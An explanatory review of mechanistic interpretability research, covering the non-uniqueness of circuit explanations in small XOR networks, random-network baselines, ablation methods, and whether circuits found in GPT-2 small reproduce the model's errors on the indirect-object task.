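Both strategies start from a fixed behaviour, such as "the network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1", so both are behaviour-first, however long researchers then spend studying the internals. A mechanism-first researcher would start with a neuron or an attention head and investigate which outputs it helps to produce.

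The two strategies resemble two approaches described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. In concept-based work, they start with a human concept and look for parts that correspond to it. The match with Méloux and colleagues' strategies is loose, partly because researchers can take a whole network apart before choosing any output to explain, so reverse engineering can be mechanism-first. A concept is also much less than an algorithm, since finding where a network encodes that a noun is plural doesn't show what the network does with that information.

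Researchers who start with an algorithm can only find one they have already thought of. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum we do on a clock face. The transformer used a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect, whereas people might use simple carrying. Méloux and colleagues say nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

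### Three tests for a mechanism

The main example is exclusive or, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is with three simpler operations, called logic gates:

$$A \text{ XOR } B = (A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND } (A \text{ NAND } B).$$

OR is 1 unless both inputs are 0, and NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1.

| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
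| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Where-then-what uses two tests. The first measures circuit error, which is how often a circuit gives the wrong output when every other neuron and connection is removed. A circuit with no error is a perfect circuit. The next test is whether the circuit has a consistent mapping, which assigns a gate to each neuron in the circuit so that the neuron's activations for "0" and for "1" don't overlap.

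We can often interpret the same neuron as several different gates. Suppose that a neuron's activations on the four rows of the table are 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.7. The neuron computes OR if we count every value above 0.5 as a 1, and AND if we count only values above 1.2. This choice limits which gates we can assign in the next layer, but may still leave several possibilities.

What-then-where uses a harder test, the interchange intervention. Take the input A=1, B=1, for which the algorithm above outputs 0 because NAND is 0. Now run the network on A=0, B=1, where NAND is 1, and copy the activations that supposedly hold the NAND value into the first run. OR is still 1, so the algorithm predicts that the output will change to 1. This is activation patching with a prediction attached. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the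 algorithm predicts. If there are *N* swaps,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network's output}_i = \text{algorithm's output}_i\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

One successful swap is weak evidence that the neuron computes NAND. If the neuron actually held the final answer, which the network then copied to its output, it would still pass the swap just described, because the final answer for A=0, B=1 is also 1. But it would fail if the donor were A=0, B=0, because the algorithm would still predict an output of 1, since NAND is 1 there too, while the neuron would carry over a 0. Across all 16 combinations of recipient and donor, this neuron would agree with the algorithm 11 times, for an IIA of about 0.69.

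This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching activations in the network always lead to matching results. The full theory also requires the algorithm to account for every state of the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA does not check this, so an algorithm can score perfectly while leaving some neurons unexplained.

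### Tens of thousands of perfect accounts

The XOR network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. Méloux and colleagues trained it on zeros and ones with random noise added, until it computed XOR perfectly. Then they listed all its circuits and, for each perfect circuit, every consistent way to assign logic gates to its neurons.

An exhaustive search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For what-then-where, the researchers picked two candidate algorithms by hand and tested every way of placing the intermediate steps in groups of neurons. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways between them, even with nested placements counted only once. The real number is probably higher, since 56 formulas for XOR are simple enough for a network of this depth. The search for interpretations also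 did not cover gates that the network might spread over several neurons.

These figures may overstate how seriously the accounts conflict. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, two accounts conflict if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The first kind of conflict is serious, but the second may not be, because a network can do the same job twice, like the husky classifier with two snow detectors. Perfect circuits can also contain one another, so 85 circuits are not necessarily 85 competing explanations.

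Even so, the results undermine a common way of arguing for a mechanism. A researcher who had found only one of these circuits and a neat interpretation of it could truthfully have reported that the circuit reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and readers would not have known that the others existed.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained when they used sparsity as the criterion, and they doubt that an explanation with a completely different algorithm should be rejected because it uses one more neuron.

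### Different accounts of the same error

Since the XOR network made no errors, all these accounts explain correct answers. But suppose a similar network receives the noisy inputs 0.8 and 1.1, which should count as 1 and 1, and outputs 1 instead of 0.

On the account with OR and NAND, the obvious suspect is the NAND step, which should have been 0. But XOR also has another formula:

$$A \text{ XOR } B = (A \text{ AND NOT } B) \text{ OR } (B \text{ AND NOT } A).$$

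This account has no NAND step, so either one of the two bracketed steps must have given 1 when both should have given 0, or the final OR must have failed. The accounts agree on all four rows of the table, and each may have passed every test on the network's correct answers, but an engineer would look for the fault in different neurons depending on which account they used.

The engineer could run the network on the noisy input and copy in the supposed NAND activation from a clean run on 1 and 1. If this restored the 0, it would support the first account. But a swap at the neurons identified in the second account might restore it too. Accounts that agree on every tested input can therefore imply different causes for an error, and we can't determine which cause is correct from how well each account fits the right answers. The error may help us choose between them, since some circuits that are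 perfect on the clean inputs may get the noisy one right and so fail to reproduce the network's error.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method may also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The scanner had measured so many spots that some would appear to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

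*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run their whole analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. It gives many examples. Maps of which parts of an image matter to a classifier can still look sensible after its weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. The paper also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks.

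The proposed remedy is to run the same method on random versions of the network and check whether the real one does better. Let *T* measure how well the explanation fits, for example a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes *T* for the trained network and for *B* copies with random weights, and then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B+1}.$$

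If none of 100 random copies does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Comparing probes on a trained network with probes on random copies of it can change the conclusion. In one experiment, probes predicted from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But their results were not statistically significantly different from those of probes on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer, though there was a trend in favour of the original BERT in the later layers.

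Suppose BERT classifies a negative review as positive, but a probe correctly reads "negative" from a middle layer. If a probe trained on a version of BERT with random weights does just as well, the first probe's success is no evidence that BERT computed the right answer and then lost it. Both probes may be reading information that was already in the words of the review.

A random network is not always the best comparison, because the right one depends on the question. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The unprocessed vectors for the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When the experimenters kept these vectors and randomised only the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better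 than that. So training the upper layers made a difference, but much of the information about location was already in the input vectors.

### Asking more questions of the network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". A trained network may easily do so and still have thousands of rival explanations. In statistics, a question is identifiable if the evidence could single out one answer. The paper argues that most questions researchers ask about mechanisms are not identifiable.

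It gives two reasons, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the same data equally well, just as the networks that relied on snow and those that relied on brightness both fitted the original photographs. It mainly affects probes and other methods that predict one thing from another, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations to consider. Overdetermination means that several causes in a network are each enough to produce the output. It mainly affects ablation and the search for circuits, and restricting the explanations is not enough to solve it.

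The paper shows this with a network even smaller than the XOR one. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes P and Q each copy it, and the output is P OR Q. A circuit with only P, with Q ablated to 0, always gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only Q. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie, and no preference that treats P and Q alike can break it. But forcing one node to 1 while the input is 0 separates the candidates:

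| | Normal output | P forced to 1, X = 0 | Q forced to 1, X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only P | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only Q | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with P and Q | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network every time. The paper generalises this by scoring an explanation *e* on its average error over a set of questions *q*:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

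Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives, *D* measures how far apart they are, and *μ* is the weight given to each question. The task is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the lowest score. Adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

The remedy works here because we already knew which nodes to force. In a large network, researchers don't know which interventions would distinguish the competing explanations. Interchange interventions would resolve the case of P and Q, but the XOR experiment shows that they aren't always enough. When the evidence leaves several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them, not just the one the method happened to find. For an error, researchers might report that either of two components could have caused it. This is less satisfying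 than naming one, but an engineer who reads it will know that repairing only one may not be enough.

### Is there only one right explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a trained network already contains an explanation, which they call the "ur-explanation", and that each network has only one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case on the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend the view that successful scientific theories are roughly true. If a theory were badly wrong, it would be a miracle that it kept making accurate predictions about new cases. By this reasoning, the internal structures of trained networks probably correspond to something real in the world, because the networks make accurate predictions about new data. Likewise, a researcher's explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it accurately predicts a network's activations at each layer and holds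 up under interventions.

The XOR results cast doubt on the second step. Tens of thousands of accounts passed the tests, so passing was no miracle, and incompatible accounts can't all be right. The argument also supports less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude from it, since at best it shows that a successful explanation is close to the truth. They state that the ur-explanation is unique, but they don't derive this from the argument.

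They can reply that explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard than the ones Méloux and colleagues tested. It requires a match at every layer, whereas a perfect circuit may ignore some neurons, and a consistent mapping reduces each activation to 0 or 1. A stricter test would eliminate many of the 45,543 interpretations, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

A network carries out just one computation on each input. It is harder to tell whether only one *short* account of that computation is correct, and whether researchers could identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open whether there is only one correct account, but argues that even someone who believes in a single true algorithm needs evidence that can identify it.

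Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that explanations need not be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any account that lets them do so may be enough. This view goes further than the familiar point that different purposes call for different explanations, because the rival XOR accounts all serve the same purpose.

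When an error has more than one possible explanation, whether we need to choose among them depends on what we want to do about the error. We don't have to choose if they all lead to the same repair, but we do if the error comes from a NAND step in one explanation and, in another, from a step that the first doesn't contain.

### From six neurons to billions of weights

Méloux and colleagues repeated their searches on networks of different sizes. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which they found no account. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

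Larger networks had more accounts, but giving a network more to compute had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer trained to compute several gates at once, the number of accounts fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. A large language model is much bigger than these networks, but it also has to perform vastly more tasks. These differences would have opposite effects on the number of accounts, and the experiments cover too small a range to show which effect would be stronger.

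The XOR task is also unusually easy for a false account to fit, because it has only four inputs apart from the noise. An account of how GPT-2 small handles the indirect-object task can fail on any of 100,000 sentences.

Méloux and colleagues also tried one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by several layers of three. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part. If the large first part contains any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that a large network can have many valid circuits. But they counted circuits only in the small part, which is about the size of the XOR network, so we learn little about the large part.

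Researchers can't run the same search on a language model. The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are about 260,000 ways to keep some and drop the rest. In GPT-2 small, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ ways to keep or drop the attention heads alone.

There is some evidence that large models share the underlying problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues of the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a language model sometimes compensated when one component was ablated. The same kind of redundancy gave the network with P and Q two equally good circuits. The study doesn't show that language models have thousands of incompatible explanations, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in them. But they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in large models should have to show why. Until someone does, finding one circuit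 that fits a language model's behaviour is weak evidence that no other circuit would fit it equally well.

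## Testing circuits on the model's wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues ran circuits found in GPT-2 small on prompts where the model gives the wrong name, and the circuits usually gave the right one. The same circuits match the model closely on average, so a circuit may describe how a model does a task and still leave out what causes its errors. How strongly the result supports this depends on how researchers find the circuits and what they substitute for the parts of the model outside them.

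### The published circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, using path patching. They ran GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. If the head normally raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John", Mary's lead should shrink. Replacing the contribution of any of three heads in the later layers shrank the lead a lot, and replacing that of either of two others increased it.

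They then looked for what controls the three helpful heads. A head sets its attention weights by matching a query from its own position against a key from each position it can look at, and the contents it brings over are called values. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the queries of the three heads and found four earlier heads that direct their attention. They repeated the procedure on those four, and so on back towards the input. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

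| Group | Heads | What they do in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to send a similar signal |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, use these signals to turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
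| Name Mover | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | At the end, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over if the Name Movers stop working |

The S stands for "subject", which is John. Good evidence supports some of these roles. When Wang and colleagues calculated what a Name Mover would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The backups were unexpected. Ablating all three Name Movers reduced the average lead of the right name by only 5%.

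The circuit on its own kept 87% of the model's average lead. Wang and colleagues also tried a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. Searching for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by 3.09 logits, almost as much as the model's average lead of 3.56, so they knew the circuit was missing something.

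### Automatic searches

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the pruning with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. Starting at the output, it takes each edge in turn and overwrites what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the pattern under study. It then measures the change in the model's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If *G* is the model, *H* the circuit so far, and *H*′ the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

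$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and testing them one at a time is slow. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted value *z*′ and its normal value *z* by the gradient, which is the rate at which some loss *L* changes as the edge's value changes:

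$$\text{score} = (z' - z)\cdot\nabla L.$$

For the indirect-object task, *L* could be John's logit minus Mary's. The estimate fails when the loss is flat near the normal value but steep further away. If *z* is 2, *z*′ is 0 and the gradient at *z* is 0, the score is 0 even if corrupting the edge would make the model answer wrongly. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and normal inputs. If the gradients at five such blends are −0.9, −0.7, −0.3, −0.1 and 0, their average is −0.4 and the score becomes −2 × −0.4 = 0.8. They call this method EAP-IG, with IG short for "integrated gradients".

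Backpropagation calculates gradients from the loss back to the first layer, but an edge's score estimates a forward causal effect, the change in the loss if the edge carried its corrupted value. Path patching and ACDC also work back from the output. All three methods start with a behaviour. In the usual workflow, as Conmy and colleagues describe it, researchers choose the behaviour, prompts that produce it and a measure of success before they test any component.

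### What replaces the missing parts

To run a circuit alone, experimenters have to set the output of every component outside it to some value. Wang and colleagues used each component's average output over similar sentences, which is called mean ablation. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt. Optimal ablation uses a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

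Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024) because replacing a component's value can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that later parts of the network need, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also give those parts false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a value taken from a sentence about Samuel can make later heads act as if Samuel were in the current sentence too. On the indirect-object task, the median component's measured importance under optimal ablation was 33% of what it was under mean ablation and 18% of what it was under resampling. Since all these methods delete the same information, the extra damage under mean ablation and resampling must have come from spoofing.

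The choice of ablation method also affects how good a circuit seems. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested Wang and colleagues' circuit under several procedures. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% when Miller and colleagues kept track of word positions. Scores also varied widely between single prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, as one would expect from dividing by the model's lead when that lead is close to zero.

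Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to do. In a tiny transformer built from a known program, one connection carried only information about word positions. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit needs the connection. Either result can be correct, depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

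In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which circuits differed most from their models. The indirect-object circuit's worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. In the ten worst, GPT-2 small preferred the right name, while the circuit usually preferred "them". Wang and colleagues' account gives the object no role, so these cases hinted that something outside the circuit was responding to it.

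### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues looked at the opposite mismatch, where the model is wrong and the circuit is right. They compare the circuit's choice with the model's choice, whether or not the model is correct, and split the results in two. In the notation for choices and correct answers used earlier, with *C* for the circuit and *M* for the model,

$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr\big(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y\big), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr\big(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y\big).$$

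The first is correct agreement and the second is error agreement. When the model answers wrongly, the circuit agrees only if it gives the *same* wrong answer. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that disagrees with the model on an error has given the right name.

They tested the manual circuit and three that algorithms had found, including one from Edge Pruning, a method that trains an adjustable gate on every edge. Under mean ablation, the results on the indirect-object task were:

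| Circuit | Average faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 264 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The EAP-IG circuit did best on errors, but it is also by far the largest of the three automatic circuits, with a fifth of the model's edges.

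Average faithfulness here is a behavioural measure. If *m̄* is the average margin of the right name over the wrong one, and ∅ is an empty circuit with everything ablated, then

$$F = \frac{\bar{m}_C - \bar{m}_\varnothing}{\bar{m}_M - \bar{m}_\varnothing}.$$

A score of 1 means that, on average, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does. Two of the circuits score above 1, so on average they favour it more strongly than the model they are supposed to describe.

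Errors hardly affect this score because there are so few of them. Suppose the model's average margin is 3.6, the empty circuit's is 0, and the model's margin is −0.5 on each of its 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. A circuit with a margin of +0.5 on those 884 prompts, and the same margins as the model on all the others, would have an average margin less than 0.01 higher. It would score about 1.002 but reproduce none of the errors. Measuring how often the circuit and the model give the same answer, without separating right answers from wrong ones, has the same weakness. At the rates in the table, the manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a circuit that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1%.

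The algorithms may have missed the errors only because they saw so few while searching. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half of the weight in an ACDC search. Average agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. At those rates, in a sample of 100,000 prompts, the circuits would match about 245 more of the model's errors and about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers.

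They also used tasks on which models err more often, taken from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods. Google's Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the hard multiple-choice science questions used in the circuit search. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones, so a shortage of errors can't fully explain the gap.

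### Repairing the circuit

Zhang and colleagues next looked for nodes missing from the manual circuit. They defined a node as one head at one kind of position, such as the end of the sentence or the recipient's name. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 25 kinds of position make 3,600 nodes. The circuit already included 26 of these, which left 3,574 candidates.

They had 42,584 training prompts, including 463 on which the model was wrong. At each step, they used gradients to estimate which additions would help most, then ran the circuit with the best candidates switched fully on. They tried the top four singly and in pairs, and in larger groups of up to 16. The score increased with error agreement, with a small penalty for each added node and a large penalty if correct agreement fell more than half a percentage point below the original circuit's. Finally, they used separate validation prompts to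 delete additions that contributed little, which left 63.

They then froze the circuit and ran it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors, or 14.2%. The extended one reproduced 169, or 75.1%, but agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit thus reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement with the correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point loss the researchers had planned to allow.

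Adding 63 nodes to a 26-node circuit might make it match the model better whichever nodes they are, because the circuit then contains more of the model. Random extensions with a similar structure did help, reproducing between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%, but all were far below 75.1%.

The added nodes could also have made the circuit favour the subject's name in general, which would produce more wrong names without capturing what causes the model's errors. To test this, the researchers added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, large enough to lower correct agreement to the same 98.93%. This circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The researchers also tried replacing the missing parts with values typical of errors. This raised error agreement, but a constant shift towards the subject's name raised it at least as much.

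### What the missing parts do

Two computations that the original circuit omits account for many of the recovered errors. One depends on the object, and it led GPT-2 small to complete "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with Courtney instead of Sara. Information about the object changes what the S-Inhibition heads read from Courtney's second mention. This changes the signal they send to the Name Movers' queries, so the Name Movers attend to Courtney and copy the wrong name.

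Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 137 newly reproduced errors. They patched the changed part of the S-Inhibition signal from the extended circuit into the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit, leaving the keys and values alone. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The original circuit therefore already contained the heads that produce these errors and lacked only some of their input.

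Next, they replaced the added heads' information about the object with what those heads would supply if the object were a snack. This restored the right name in the extended circuit on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs at their original values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition heads, but on 39 prompts the correction worked without them. The experiment doesn't show why a bone affects the answer differently from a snack.

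In the other computation, five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the recipient's name, which changes the name's keys before any later head attends to it. Ordinary Name Movers then retrieve the name less, while Negative Name Movers retrieve it more and push its logit down. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Patching the keys at the subject's name, or everywhere else in the sentence, reproduced none.

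Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either change alone is enough to produce the wrong name on at least 18 prompts. Those errors are overdetermined, like the output of the network with P and Q. The extended circuit also leaves 56 of the 225 errors unexplained.

### Close calls and other complications

Models tend to make errors when their chosen answer leads the alternatives by only a small margin, so a small disturbance could change it. A circuit that only disturbed the model slightly would therefore lose many errors while preserving most correct answers. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had about the same margin.

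The gap remained on the indirect-object task. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched errors. It gave the right name on the other 85.2% of those errors, all of which were close calls. The circuit therefore pushes towards the right name almost regardless of what the model does, whereas a random disturbance would have turned right answers wrong about as often as it turned wrong answers right.

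Matching mattered more on the science questions. For a circuit with 2% of the edges of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, correct agreement was 80.0% on all the hard questions but 46.7% on the matched ones, which is below its error agreement of 54.9%. On easier questions, Gemma's circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at several sizes. The gap is therefore real in some settings, but in others it mostly reflects how hard it is to reproduce any close call.

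Error agreement also depends heavily on the type of ablation. For the manual circuit, it was 15.2% with mean ablation, 40.6% with resampling and 10.0% with optimal ablation. With resampling, the circuit gives the wrong name more often but is hardly any better at giving it on the same prompts as the model, which is the effect spoofing would have. On close calls, the resampled circuit gave the right name on 71.3% of the model's successes and 60.0% of its errors, a difference of 11 points, compared with 10 under mean ablation.

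The repair also improved error agreement less under resampling, by 20 points (from 40.9% to 60.9%) instead of 61, but correct agreement rose as well, from 91.4% to 97.7%.

The clearest exception is a task called Docstring, in which a four-layer transformer has to continue the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next argument, chosen from 14 candidates. The model gets this wrong on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, and under resampling it reproduced 66.3% of each. A circuit is unlikely to pick the same wrong answer out of 14 by chance, so the result on errors is impressive, and it shows that circuits can reproduce errors. But the same circuit fails to reproduce about a third of the model's correct answers, and under optimal ablation a 30-point gap between agreement on correct answers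 and agreement on errors returns. Other small gaps on this task are less encouraging. The manual circuit's gap fell from 41 points to 8 under resampling, mainly because its agreement on correct answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

The indirect-object errors are also a narrow class, because they include only prompts on which the model ranks the wrong name above the right one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was correct on only 79.7% of prompts in a separate run of the task, so other researchers may be counting many outputs as errors that Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

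### Were these circuits meant to explain errors?

One could object that the test is unfair because these circuits were meant to explain how the model succeeds, so failing to explain its errors doesn't make them defective. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the recipient, and they defined a faithful circuit as one that can perform the task as well as the whole model. Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-2 small could do, and for one task they removed the prompts on which it did badly.

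Researchers already recognise that circuits can serve different purposes, and *MIB* scores them in two ways. The CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, while the CMD rewards circuits that prefer the right answer as strongly as the model does. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the CMD may suit researchers who want the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that a method can get a bad CMD by correctly finding the components that harm performance.

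Switching to the CMD wouldn't have revealed the missing errors. Gemma's circuits on the hard science questions had a CMD of 0.055 (0 is perfect), but the small circuit described above reproduced only slightly more than half of the model's errors. The CMD compares averages over prompts, and half of its weight falls on circuits that keep at least half of the edges.

The objection is a fair defence of the manual circuit as an account of how the model succeeds, but not of the three automatic circuits. Zhang and colleagues searched for those with a KL objective, which compares the circuit's output probabilities with the model's and never uses the right answers. The automatic circuits are therefore meant to match the model even when it is wrong, and they fail to do so.

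Even for the manual circuit, explaining success is hard to separate from explaining failure. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to contain all the parts that the model uses for the task, and they included the Negative Name Movers, which work against the right answer. In 120 of the 137 traced errors, a changed signal from the S-Inhibition heads was enough to make the published circuit fail. The object affects the same heads that normally find the recipient, so an account of those heads that leaves out the object is incomplete. Accepting the objection also means accepting that a circuit found and scored on success can't be used to diagnose errors without further testing.

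### Necessary but not sufficient

Zhang and colleagues call exact error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour. One of their experiments clearly shows why it isn't sufficient. They took a circuit from Qwen-2.5, a small model by Alibaba, and added a fitted constant to the logit of each answer letter. This raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3% without changing anything inside the circuit. Several incompatible accounts can also reproduce the same outputs, as the tiny networks showed.

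It is harder to say in what sense the test is necessary. If a circuit outputs Sara where the model outputs Courtney, the circuit may lack whatever made the model choose Courtney, or the replacement values may have disturbed it. A single mismatch on a close call isn't enough to determine which. Hundreds of mismatches that nearly all favour the right name, whether the replacement values are averages or come from optimal ablation, are much harder to blame on disturbance. So the requirement is reasonable for a class of errors and a stated ablation, but too strict for each error taken separately. It also applies only to explanations that can be run to produce an output. The statement that the model would have chosen Sara if Courtney had given a snack can't be run, but it may still be a good explanation of one error.

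The researchers first ran GPT-2 small on tens of thousands of prompts and marked its wrong answers. The search then rewarded any addition that reproduced those errors. The results on 26,000 new prompts show that the added parts weren't fitted only to the training examples, but the search still could not have started without a list of the model's wrong answers. The repair therefore doesn't show that studying a model's internals would have revealed its errors in advance.

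## Tracing particular kinds of error to internal causes

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how small language models check a sum. They found a mechanism in the models' correct answers and used it to predict which wrong sums the models would accept.

### Accepting wrong sums

They showed four models short solutions to arithmetic word problems, with endings such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and had each model state whether the solution was valid. In some solutions they replaced one of the two 13s with another number between 10 and 19. The error to explain is the model's wrong verdict, not the mistake they planted in the solution.

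To find the parts involved, Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching on pairs of solutions, one with a mistake and one without, that the model had judged correctly. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's edges were enough to recover almost all of its preference for the right verdict. Some of the heads these edges connect, in the lower and middle layers, attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when the two match. The researchers call these consistency heads.

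If a model checks a solution by comparing these two numbers, it should miss a mistake that appears in both. "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" is wrong but consistent. The models did miss most such mistakes. In this table, a pair counts as correct only if the model rejects the wrong solution and also accepts the right one:

| Model | Mistake in the sum only | Mistake in the final answer only | Same mistake in both |
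|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
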